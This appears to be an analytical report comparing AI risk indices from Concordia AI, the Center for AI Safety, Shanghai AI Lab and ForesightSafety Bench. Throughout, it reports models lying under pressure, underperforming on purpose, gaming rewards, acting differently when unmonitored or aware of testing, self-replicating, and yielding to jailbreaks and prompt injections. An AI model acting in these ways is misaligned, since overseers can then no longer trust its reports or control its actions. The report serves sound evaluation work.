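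It is still unclear whether Grok's loss-of-control index rose because newer versions were less honest, more capable, or both. If they were less honest, xAI would need to change its training, while if they were more capable, it might need stricter limits on what the model can do.

The clearest evidence that capability is the main cause comes from reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. In a hypothetical example, a model without reasoning that scores 40 on capability and 70 on safety has an index of 12 under the full product, while a reasoning model that scores 70 on both has an index of 21.

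Because this was not a controlled experiment, some of the capability gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models may have other causes. Reasoning models tend to be newer, and their developers may have had more money and better data. Concordia AI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on, and testing it again with reasoning off would show how much reasoning adds to its capability and whether it changes the refusal rate.

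The most capable models were mostly proprietary, but across the whole group, open-weight and proprietary models had similar capability and safety scores, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. If this means lower capability, it is reassuring, because fewer dangerous skills were available for anyone to download. Lower safety would be bad news, though perhaps less bad than it first seems, since a determined user can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway.

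### Why the record can rise while most models get safer

Concordia AI's claim that risks rose sharply is true of the riskiest models but less true of frontier models in general, since two of the best-known families stayed low-risk and three others improved in the misuse domains. The invented figures below show how risk can rise sharply in the riskiest models while other models stay low-risk or improve.

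| Period | Risk Index of each new model | Average of new models | Cumulative maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 26, 34 | 26.7 | 34 |
| Second | 14, 18, 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Third | 10, 12, 17 | 13 | 40 |

In the second period, two of the three developers have lower risk than any developer had in the first, but the third developer has the highest risk so far. In the third period, every new model is safer than every model from the first period, but the cumulative maximum stays the same. A reader who sees only the last column would conclude that nothing had improved.

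The highest index also tends to rise as more models are tested. Suppose that models' indices always follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8. The highest index will average about 32 among 10 models and about 37 among 40. That is a rise of about 15 per cent, almost as much as the chemical index rose in a year. Measurement error also tends to raise the highest index, because the top model is more likely than others to have been scored too high by chance.

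The maximum is still worth watching because people who want to cause harm can choose their model, and they are likely to choose one that is both capable and easy to misuse. Safer models don't help much if one such model is available. That model can be an old one, such as an early DeepSeek or Qwen version whose weights people have kept.

A median would be useful alongside the maximum because it shows what a typical developer is doing. If the median falls while the maximum rises, a regulator should probably concentrate on the few developers at the top. If both rise, the problem is more widespread, and rules for the whole industry make more sense.

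### Diverging trends in early 2026

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, presented the report for the first quarter of 2026 under the headline "Frontier AI Risk Trends Are Splitting Apart". Safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety in the loss-of-control domain had stagnated.

In its first report, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had improved in cyber offense, biology and chemistry. It did not report a similar improvement for them in loss of control, where the cumulative maximum had risen most.

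One likely reason for the split is that misuse safeguards are easier to improve. A developer can collect harmful requests, train the model to decline them and put a filter in front of it. Many developers' safeguards were still weak in 2025, so they could improve a lot by copying what worked for others. Refusal tests are also public, and a developer can train its models on similar questions. Some of the improvement may be specific to the tests and disappear when an attacker phrases the request in a new way.

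Honesty may have stagnated partly because it is harder to train. Developers reward models for following instructions, which could make them worse on MASK, where the pressure to lie usually comes from the instructions. There may also be less commercial pressure to improve honesty. Customers and journalists will notice a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, but they may never find out that it misrepresented what it believed. A simpler possibility is that developers put less work into this domain.

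The Risk Index can rise even when misuse safeguards improve. Suppose a model's capability score is 47 per cent higher than its predecessor's, matching the growth in the average of the best cyber scores in the first report, and the predecessor had a safety score of 70. Under the full product, the new model needs a safety score of almost 80 to keep the index level. If it reaches only 75, the index rises by about 23 per cent.

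Loss of control would have no such offset, so if safety stagnates, the product rises exactly as fast as capability. The two trends in the headline could therefore raise the indices in every domain, with the loss-of-control index rising fastest.

### The severalfold rise in version 2.0

The severalfold rise that Concordia AI announced on August 12 is much larger than any change in the first report. An index rising 50 per cent a year, the fastest rise in 2025, would triple in about 2.7 years, and one rising 17 per cent a year would triple in about seven. Version 2.0 appeared less than ten months after the end of the third quarter of 2025.

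Growth may really have accelerated that much, or Concordia AI may have measured the rise over a longer period, starting with models from 2024 or earlier. Much of the rise may instead come from the new version's tests or scale. The announcement's headline does not specify the period or the domains.

Weaker safeguards are an unlikely general explanation, at least for misuse, because Concordia AI had reported improvements in that area ten weeks earlier. A single badly protected model could still set a record in any domain, but Concordia AI reported that multiple models crossed the threshold. That makes one outlier a less likely explanation, although the models could all be from one family.

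The headline does not name the models. If the pattern from 2025 continued, they are more likely to come from developers with capable models and mediocre safeguards than from OpenAI or Anthropic. That pattern may not have lasted, because the low indices of GPT and Claude depended on very good safety scores. If version 2.0 includes stronger jailbreaks, the indices of these two families could rise the most, since under the full product a modest fall from a high safety score can triple the index.

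The launch took place at a forum on frontier AI and agents that Concordia AI held during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Speakers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations' envoy for technology. Wang and Gao (2026) covered the forum for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV the same day in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* ("Several AI safety governance results released together in Shanghai"). They reported that more than 20 experts and policymakers attended and that monitoring frontier AI risks was one of the three main themes. They also reported that the organisers released five major results, including technical tools, grading standards, emergency plans and an industry survey.

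Wang and Gao's positive coverage described the five results as a complete system for managing AI safety but gave no scores, so their readers would not have learned that any index had risen. That is reasonable for same-day coverage of a forum, but the evidence for the severalfold rise comes from Concordia AI's own account.

The newsletter AI Safety in China had not announced a newer edition of the report by late November 2026. Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that month covers only one model and is not part of the series. The newsletter reported changes at several Chinese developers, including limits on cyber offense in Moonshot AI's Kimi and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If Moonshot trained Kimi to refuse more requests, the next edition's scores should reflect that. A staged release is unlikely to affect the scores, since the benchmarks do not measure who has access.

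### Which editions are comparable

The next table is a guide to reading the three sets of results together.

| Comparison | How far readers can trust it |
|---|---|
| Models within the 2025 Q3 report | Well, if Concordia AI ran every model through the same tests |
| 2025 Q3 with 2026 Q1 | Fairly well, if the tests, weights and scaling stayed the same |
| Either report with version 2.0 | Poorly, unless Concordia AI has rescored the older models |
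| Scores on a single benchmark across editions | Well, if the questions, settings and grading stayed the same |

Changes in the group of models make reports hard to compare even when the method stays the same. If the share of models that refuse most harmful biology requests were to rise from 15 to 25 per cent between reports, developers might have improved their safeguards, or Concordia AI might have dropped some old, weak models from the group. With few models, the shares also move in large steps. All the shares in the first report are multiples of five, so Concordia AI either rounded them or tested a number of models such as 20 or 40. With 20 models, each model would account for 5 points.

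Individual benchmark scores are the best way to compare versions of the report because they don't depend on the weights Concordia AI uses in its index. If the best Cybench score rose from 40 in the first report to 80 in a later one, models would clearly have become better at these hacking tasks, whatever happened to the index. Safety scores are harder to compare. StrongREJECT results, for example, depend on which jailbreaks the tester includes, and a set of 31 methods that was demanding in 2025 may be easy to resist for models whose developers have since studied them.

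Rescoring old models on the version 2.0 tests would solve most of these problems, but not for every developer. Companies eventually withdraw proprietary models, and some change a model without changing its name. Open-weight models stay the same, so Concordia AI can rerun a DeepSeek or Qwen model from 2025 at any time, but it may no longer be able to rerun a GPT or Claude model from that year. The models it could rescore most reliably would then come mainly from the families whose indices rose and fell in 2025. A conversion between the two versions that fits these models might not fit models with much stronger safeguards.

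## The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the WMDP and MASK benchmarks, publishes a score that it also calls a Risk Index. Its formula is far simpler than Concordia AI's, and the result of each test is public, so anyone can check the total.

The Risk Index is part of the AI Dashboard, which the Center for AI Safety launched in late 2025. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes three leaderboards. The first ranks models on text tasks such as coding, systems administration and abstract reasoning, and the second on visual tasks such as navigation and intuitive physics. Each averages five benchmarks. The third is the Risk Index, which averages six. The Center runs the tests itself instead of collecting results from developers, so differences between models' scores should not come from differences in method. The dashboard also tracks the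 industry's progress towards artificial general intelligence, the automation of paid remote work, and self-driving cars.

### Six tests of behaviour

| Test | What it measures | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Whether the model answers hazardous virology questions | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Agent Red Teaming | Whether attacks make an AI agent break its rules | Compliance with harmful requests |
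| MASK | Whether pressure makes the model lie | Dishonesty |
| Machiavelli | How much the model deceives others in 30 text-based games | Dishonesty |
| TextQuests Harm | How readily the model does harm in text adventure games | Harmful choices |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | How far the model's stated confidence is from its accuracy on 2,500 academic questions | Overconfidence |

Gray Swan and AISI built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from jailbreaks that people submitted to a large competition, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* page. Some are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent will read, such as a web page. A successful attack may make the agent leak confidential information or do something its operator has forbidden.

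For the virology test, experts marked the questions a model should refuse because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. The index counts the questions the model doesn't refuse, so 100 is the worst score. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 100 in autumn 2025. The model is very unlikely to have got every expert-level question right, so the score almost certainly reflects willingness to answer, whether or not the answers are correct.

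None of the six tests measures dangerous skill. The full Virology Capabilities Test does, but the Center uses only the refusal set, so a model could become much better at virology without any change in its Risk Index. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that considers the test its flagship benchmark, reports that frontier models have surpassed human experts on biology tasks of this kind.

Greater ability makes a model look safer on the overconfidence test. Suppose a model always reports 90 per cent confidence. If it gets 20 per cent of the exam questions right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 70 points. If its successor gets 50 per cent right and still reports 90 per cent confidence, the gap shrinks to 40. The Risk Index falls by 5 points only because the new model answers more questions correctly.

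### From six results to one score

All six results run from 0 to 100, with lower scores being safer, so the Center can average them without rescaling. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reproduces the dashboard's results for eight flagship models as of May 15, 2026.

| Model | Agent attacks | Virology | Over-confidence | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests | Risk Index |
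|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | none | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
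| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7's six test scores add up to 208.8 (44.5 + 42.3 + 28.1 + 17.1 + 56.0 + 20.8), and dividing by six gives an index of 34.8. A six-point change on a single test therefore moves the index by one point. If Opus 4.7 had refused none of the virology questions instead of more than half of them, its index would have been 44.4, slightly above GPT-5.5's.

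### A capable model that behaves well

A model with a low Risk Index can still have very dangerous skills. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the two lowest indices in May 2026. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Opus 4.7 needed at least the protections it calls ASL-3, because the model could combine knowledge from several fields in ways relevant to catastrophic biological weapons. It also reported that the model scored 96 per cent on 35 challenges from the hacking benchmark Cybench. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" capability, one level below its top category, for both biological and cyber risk.

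Concordia AI's Risk Index has a capability score that would reflect this. Readers of the Center's index have to factor in capability separately, which can change the ranking. In a hypothetical example, one model has a capability score of 90 and a Risk Index of 35, and another has scores of 40 and 60. The second looks riskier on the Center's leaderboard, but multiplying capability by the Risk Index and dividing by 100 gives 31.5 for the first and 24 for the second.

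The Center's text and vision leaderboards can only partly substitute for a capability score of this kind, because they measure general ability. A model's coding rank is some guide to its ability to write an exploit, but its intuitive physics rank is little guide to whether it can help someone grow a pathogen.

There is a good argument for leaving capability out. As the Future of Life Institute explains, the six tests measure traits that don't improve automatically as developers use more computing power. If they did, a company could present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice that critics call "safetywashing". An index of behaviour alone also gives developers a target they can reach without making their models less capable. The argument applies less well to the overconfidence test, where more capable models tend to score better.

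The main problem with the Risk Index is its name, which suggests an estimate of how much harm a model could do, but the score measures how often a model misbehaves in tests. A model that is very good at hacking and obeys a third of malicious requests may do more damage than a weak model that obeys them all.

Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use either. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score at the dashboard's launch, and Anthropic's own audit found it safer than earlier models. The audit also found a tendency towards dishonesty and evaluation awareness (noticing when it is being tested). A text adventure game is easy to recognise as fiction, so the two game-based scores could be too low if a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, or too high if it plays the villain because it knows that nobody will get hurt.

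### Scores at launch and in 2026

At launch, Opus 4.5 was the safest model on the Risk Index, with a score of 33.6. It was also one of the most capable, ranking second on average in text and vision. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both the text and vision leaderboards but ninth on risk.

Opus 4.7 scored 34.8 the following May, 1.2 points worse than Opus 4.5. That gap is equivalent to about seven points on one test and may be noise. Still, after roughly half a year, Anthropic's newer flagship had not improved on the best launch score.

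Other developers did improve. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition recorded the Center's scores for an earlier group of flagships. The Institute dates that evidence to no later than November 8, 2025, before the release of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5. The six companies with complete results in both sets (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai) all had a lower index in May 2026. Their average fell from 56.9 to 49.4, and the next table shows where the fall came from.

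| Test | Average of six companies, autumn 2025 | Average of six companies, May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | 70.5 | 68.5 | −2.0 |
| Virology (refusal set) | 79.8 | 78.0 | −1.8 |
| Overconfidence | 65.9 | 46.4 | −19.5 |
| MASK | 32.7 | 29.6 | −3.1 |
| Machiavelli | 73.1 | 54.8 | −18.4 |
| TextQuests Harm | 19.5 | 19.4 | −0.2 |

Overconfidence and Machiavelli account for 84 per cent of the improvement. The two tests of compliance with harmful requests, which matter most for misuse, hardly changed on average. The average for agent attacks also hides large changes in both directions, with Google DeepMind's score falling from 90.6 to 68.0 and xAI's rising from 65.0 to 90.1.

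Overconfidence probably fell at least partly because models became more knowledgeable. The Machiavelli result is harder to interpret. In autumn 2025 the six companies' scores ranged from 56 to 84, and by May 2026 all six were between 52 and 57. Several developers may have trained their models to deceive less in such games, but the sudden convergence could also come from a change in how the Center runs or scores the test. Rerunning one of the 2025 models would show whether the test changed.

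Anthropic's index improved from 38.8 to 34.8 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, even though most of its components got worse. Opus 4.7 was easier to attack (44.5 against 40.0), refused fewer hazardous virology questions (42.3 against 31.5), lied more on MASK (17.1 against 3.9) and did slightly more harm in TextQuests. Large improvements on overconfidence and Machiavelli outweighed these four declines. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet and Opus are different model lines, but someone worried about misuse would have little reason to call Opus 4.7 safer.

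The index used the same tests in May 2026 as at launch. The Center has since added another possible test, CheatBench, which its *AI Safety Research* page dates to September 28, 2026. CheatBench measures reward gaming by AI agents, which means getting credit for a task without really doing it. None of the six current tests covers reward gaming directly. Adding CheatBench would bring the index closer to the work that companies now give to agents, but it would make old and new scores as hard to compare as those of Concordia AI's two versions.

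### What equal weights do

The six tests influence the ranking unequally, even though they have equal weights. A test on which all models score about the same does little to distinguish them, as with Concordia AI's chemistry questions. In May 2026 the eight models' Machiavelli scores spanned about 14 points, while their virology scores spanned 58.

The covariance between a test's scores and the average gives that test's share of the variance in the index. For the seven models with complete results, the virology test accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance, Agent Red Teaming for 23, overconfidence for 22 and MASK for 19. Machiavelli accounts for 4 per cent and TextQuests for 1, so a third of the formula's weight has almost no effect on the models' ranking. The virology test also had the largest share in the autumn 2025 results, at 36 per cent.

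This matters most at the top of the table, where Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points, nearly all of them from virology refusals. Without the virology test, Opus 4.7 would score 33.3 and GPT-5.5 33.9, which is practically a tie. Whether the lead reflects a real difference in safety depends on whether one thinks a model should refuse those questions. They are dual-use, so a virologist may have a legitimate reason to ask them, and OpenAI may have decided that its model should answer more of them.

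The ranking is more robust than the gaps between the models' scores. If the two tests of harmful compliance together get half the weight instead of a third, the seven models stay in the same order. If they get no weight, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro change places. Dropping only the virology test swaps Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1. The choice of weights is therefore a weak objection to the Center's ranking of these seven models, and the choice of tests is a stronger one. For example, the index has no separate test of requests for help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and reweighting the existing tests cannot make up for that.

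The average also hides failures that an attacker could exploit. Grok 4.3 came third in May 2026, helped by the best TextQuests score in the group, but it was among the easiest models to hijack with agent attacks. GLM 5.1 lied slightly less than Opus 4.7 on MASK but refused fewer than 2 per cent of the hazardous virology questions. Five of the eight models scored above 98 on the virology test, meaning they refused almost no questions, so someone seeking help with a virus had several options. Three of the five, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, are open-weight models, which users can modify to remove refusals, but these models had hardly any to remove.

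A missing result can distort the average too. Qwen3.6 Max has no score for agent attacks, so its 56.3 is an average of five tests, and it ranks just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its predecessor, Qwen3-Max, scored 87.2 on that test in autumn 2025. With the same score, Qwen3.6 Max would have an index of 61.5 and rank behind Gemini and DeepSeek. Even if it had matched GPT-5.5, the best model on that test, its index would have fallen only to 53.9.

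## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk zones

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into zones and ties each zone to a course of action, whereas a Risk Index score compares models without recommending what to do next. It is the fullest example of the zone design and covers 18 models from seven developers. It applies the general framework that the lab wrote with Concordia AI.

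The lab published this first edition in July 2025 and reported that no model had crossed a red line. The table gives its verdicts.

| Area | What the lab tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Hacking competitions and simulated attacks | All green |
| Biological and chemical | Laboratory troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people and of other models | Most yellow |
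| Deception | Lying under pressure, underperforming on purpose | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model behaves differently when told that nobody is monitoring it | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without human help | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

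The lab assigns no zone to collusion because it regards collusion as a risk of whole systems, which can't be judged from the capability of a single model.

### From a threat to a zone

The lab begins each area with an E-T-C analysis, which covers the deployment environment (where someone uses the model, and with what resources), the threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do). In biology, the possible users range from organisations with hundreds of researchers to novices working at home. Experts expect help with failed experiments to make a significant difference to novices and small groups, so the lab chose to test laboratory troubleshooting. In the deception tests, the threat source is the model itself.

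The lab then sets two lines, which Tse and colleagues later adopted. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable outcome. For cyber offense, the red line is an AI system able to cause real destruction, and the yellow line indicates that a model could contribute to this in a specific scenario.

| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
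| Green | Has not crossed the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Has crossed the yellow line but not the red one | Strengthen mitigations and control deployment |
| Red | Has crossed the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately mitigated |

The lab turns a model's test results into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and places the model in the yellow zone if its score falls below the yellow line. The lab calls this a safety score even when the test measures only capability. On Cybench, the score is 1 minus the share of challenges the model solved, so a model that solves few challenges gets a high safety score.

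The lab uses the environment and the threat source to choose its tests, but not in this calculation. The same threshold applies to every model, whereas Tse and colleagues recommend stricter triggers for open-weight models, which make up 13 of the 18 here. The yellow-zone advice to control deployment also comes too late for these 13, because their weights are already public.

### Persuasion, from test to zone

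To test persuasion, the lab recruited 8,913 people, and each discussed three of nine topics, such as nuclear energy or a ban on disposable plastics, with an AI model. Each person first rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10. The model, posing as a helpful assistant, then argued for the opposite side over more than five turns, and the person gave a new rating. A conversation counted as a success if the rating moved at all in the intended direction. The table shows five of the ten models.

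| Model | Moved as intended | No change | Moved the other way | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 0.369 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 0.426 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 31.3% | 25.2% | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.1% | 31.1% | 27.8% | 0.589 |

The yellow line is 0.4, so a model crosses it by succeeding in more than 60 per cent of conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 63.1 per cent, which gives it a score of 1 − 0.631 = 0.369 and puts it in the yellow zone. For models in that zone, the lab recommends a targeted safety review, stricter alignment work and limits on particular uses before further deployment.

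The other nine models stayed on the green side of the line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 1.7 points. If the lab divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 2,700, for a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way. Claude Sonnet 4 is fairly clearly over the line, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be on either side.

The lab's success rate counts someone who goes from 2 to 3 the same as someone who goes from 2 to 9. The lab also reports no control group of people who talked to an assistant without an agenda, some of whom would probably have changed their rating anyway. Subtracting the people who moved the other way is a rough correction. It leaves 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, a much wider gap than the one between their success rates.

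The lab concluded that most models were in the yellow zone, although only one of the ten, Claude Sonnet 4, crossed the yellow line in experiments with people. The conclusion rests mainly on experiments in which models tried to persuade another model, always OpenAI's o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 93.7 per cent of the conversations that most resembled the human ones, and eight of the ten models succeeded in more than 60 per cent. But the lab also found that models are easier to persuade than people and warned against using them as direct stand-ins. Its evidence on influencing people therefore supports a yellow zone only for Claude Sonnet 4.

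A further test measured whether a model could steer o4-mini's vote on ballot proposals. The lab rescaled the safety score for this test, taking a success rate of 50 per cent as the baseline, so the 0.4 line corresponds to a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 60. Of the 23 model settings, 20 would cross the line at 60 per cent, but only nine cross it at 80.

### How close the models came to the other lines

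The next table compares each yellow line with the lowest safety score in the test. The scores for the three biological and chemical tests come from applying the lab's formulas to its published results.

| Test | Yellow line | Lowest safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 0.60 | 0.75 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| PACEbench (simulated attacks) | 0.50 | 0.58 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 0.41 | 0.45 (o4-mini) |
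| Hazardous biology | 0.55 | 0.21 (Qwen3-32B) |
| Hazardous chemistry | 0.51 | 0.33 (QwQ-32B) |
| Honesty (MASK) | 0.40 | 0.45 (DeepSeek-V3) |

The first version of PACEbench, the lab's own test, had 15 scenarios, from exploiting one known flaw to working through a chain of linked machines. No model completed the chain or got past a well-configured firewall. Those two tasks make up 35 of the 100 points if the two firewall scenarios count equally, so a model could cross the yellow line without completing either. This is sensible because an early warning should come before a model can carry out a whole attack.

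The lab put every model in the green zone for cyber offense but said it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the line. Its Cybench results depend on its settings, which allowed one run per challenge and at most 30 messages. The best Cybench score in Concordia AI's first report was exactly on Shanghai AI Lab's line. Anthropic reported 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, which is so far above the line that differences in setup are unlikely to explain the gap.

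The lab also tested several models with reasoning switched on and off, which is relevant to Concordia AI's finding that reasoning models are more capable but about equally safe. Qwen3-32B solved two Cybench challenges without reasoning and seven with it. With reasoning on, its refusal rate on SOSBench's biology requests fell from 31.8 to 19.0 per cent, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 67.9 to 95.6 per cent, so reasoning does not always weaken refusals.

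For laboratory troubleshooting, the lab set the threshold at the level of human experts, who fail 61.6 per cent of the items in BioLP-bench and 21 per cent in a second test, an average of 41.3 per cent. The best model, o4-mini, failed 45.1 per cent on average, so it stayed in the green zone. The lab had made little effort to get the models' best performance, and it suspected that with more effort they might already have passed the experts.

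For hazardous biology, the lab scores each model by averaging its error rates on two knowledge tests with its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. It sets the line at the score of a hypothetical model that matches experts on knowledge and refuses 80 per cent of the requests. Of 21 model settings, only Claude Sonnet 4 and the small Llama 3.1 8B score above the line.

Under this average, a model that answers every knowledge question correctly and refuses every harmful request scores (0 + 0 + 100 + 100)/4 = 50, which is below the line of 55. Refusal training could therefore never return such a model to the green zone. That is defensible because someone may find a way around the refusals, but it gives the developer no credit for the stronger mitigations that the yellow zone calls for.

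In chemistry, o4-mini's zone depends on a guess about how well experts would score. The lab had no expert results for two of the knowledge tests and assumed 80 per cent. This puts the chemistry line at 51.3, and o4-mini is just below it at 51.1. If the lab had assumed 81 per cent, the line would have been 50.9 and o4-mini would have been in the green zone.

The lab said only that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It did not classify them strictly by its lines because proper lines would need detailed threat modelling. It also cited earlier studies in which models that did fairly well on WMDP's multiple-choice questions gave people no significant help beyond what they could find on the internet.

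### What zones gain and what they lose

Regulators can act on a zone without knowing how the lab calculated the underlying score. With zones, the index maker does not have to decide how many points of hacking skill equal a point of virology, because each area has its own threshold. Zones also discourage readers from overinterpreting small differences. Cybench safety scores of 0.90 and 0.95, for example, lead to the same advice.

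A small difference in score can put two models in different zones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by less than 5 points in persuasion, about the same as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, but only the first pair falls on opposite sides of the line. A reader who sees only the colours would think that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more in common with Qwen2.5-72B, which was far less persuasive, than with Claude Sonnet 4. The lab largely solves this problem by publishing the scores beside the zones.

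The way the lab chose the lines is harder to fix. The lab says it based the lines for cyber offense, persuasion and honesty on its test results. The honesty line of 0.4 is just below the worst score, so every model passed. Even DeepSeek-V3, the least honest, was rated green, though it contradicted its own belief in more than half of the cases that counted. At a line of 0.5, six of the 21 settings would have been yellow. The lab calls its lines a preliminary reference, which is fair, but using them as a rule would require reasons that don't depend on how current models score.

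The finding that no model crossed a red line is also weak for cyber offense, persuasion and deception, because the lab says its tests in these areas are not realistic or comprehensive enough to determine whether a model has crossed one. It wants high-fidelity simulations of critical infrastructure, longer studies of persuasion and expert judgment. Without that work, test scores in these areas can place a model in the yellow zone but not the red zone.

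### Version 1.5

The lab published its next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), on February 15, 2026. It updated five of the seven areas and left biological and chemical risks and collusion unchanged. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. None of the 13 had been in the first edition. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were no longer among the developers covered, while Moonshot AI, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Tencent and xAI were new.

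Liu and colleagues' most direct claim about change is that the new reasoning models are significantly better at persuasion than earlier generations. This time they tested persuasion only in conversations between models. They also tested a countermeasure, a training method that cut the shifts in opinion by up to 62 per cent without reducing the models' general abilities.

In the other areas, most of the new material comes from new tests. For deception, Liu and colleagues found that further training a model on data with 1 to 5 per cent bad examples was enough to make it dishonest on other subjects. This supports the earlier worry that retraining an open-weight model could erode its honesty. For uncontrolled AI research, they studied agents that build up their own memory and tools. These agents continued to game their rewards and reuse unsafe tools at non-negligible rates, and safety reminders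 gave only superficial protection. Agents that took part in Moltbook, an online community, did not seem to become less safe. A new self-replication scenario threatened models with termination.

Because of these changes, the results can't establish a trend across all seven areas. PACEbench grew from 15 scenarios to 32, so its scores are not comparable between the editions. The contaminated-data test measures how easily training can spoil a model, while the first edition measured how the models behaved as released. The lab has only one set of results for biological and chemical risks, where it had suspected that most models were already in the yellow zone. Persuasion between models is the best candidate for a trend, if the lab kept the same topics and target model.

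The zones are also less prominent in version 1.5. The first edition's overview table gave a zone for every test except collusion. The corresponding table in version 1.5 instead describes the tests and marks the new ones, and neither the abstract nor the introduction sorts the models by colour.

The web version adds to the confusion because its pages list different risks. The project's home page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describes F1.5 as the current version and an incremental update, and still lists all seven areas. But AI45Lab's *Safety Report — F1.5* has four different categories: harmful instructions, jailbreaks, misinformation, and bias. It uses the labels "Pass" and "Monitor" instead of colours and does not name the model behind its category scores. It also covers what AI45Lab calls "front risk", which includes problems in a model's first response to a user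 and is much broader than catastrophic risk. The page describes its benchmark data as illustrative, so its numbers cannot extend the series.

### ForesightSafety Bench

A second Chinese group, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, published a wide-ranging safety test in the same month. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier evaluations, including Shanghai AI Lab's, for concentrating on known hazards and relying too much on existing datasets.

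The benchmark has 20 categories, which the institute calls pillars, divided into 94 narrower dimensions. Seven pillars cover fundamental safety, such as privacy, hate speech and illegal use. Five cover newer risks, including robots, scientific research and catastrophic or existential threats. The other eight cover particular sectors, such as healthcare and finance. The institute ranks models by how often they fail, so lower values are safer. The benchmark has no zones or lines. If the pillars count equally, catastrophic and existential risks make up a twentieth of the total.

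In the overall ranking of 18 models, Anthropic's Claude models were the safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT families close behind. DeepSeek did worse in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, where its newer V4 Pro came second to last. The DeepSeek models differ, but the choice of tests probably matters too. In ForesightSafety Bench, nearly all models did well on fundamental and sector-specific safety, which make up 15 of the 20 pillars. They did much worse on agents acting on their own, scientific research, robots, social manipulation and existential risks.

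DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek optimised for long chains of reasoning, was more vulnerable than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. This supports the idea that training for capability can weaken safeguards. By contrast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had markedly fewer failures on fundamental safety than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models with plain requests and with five kinds of jailbreak, and the models' ranking changed a lot between the two. Meta's Llama models looked robust on fundamental safety under plain requests, but jailbreaks raised their failure rates at least several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. Claude models' failure rates held steady or sometimes fell, perhaps because a disguised request can look more suspicious than a plain one. According to Tong and colleagues, the difference arises because some models' defences mainly react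 to suspicious wording in the request, while others stay consistent throughout the answer. Jailbreaks had an especially strong effect in scientific ethics and environmental safety, where several models gave out specialised knowledge when requests were presented as academic work.

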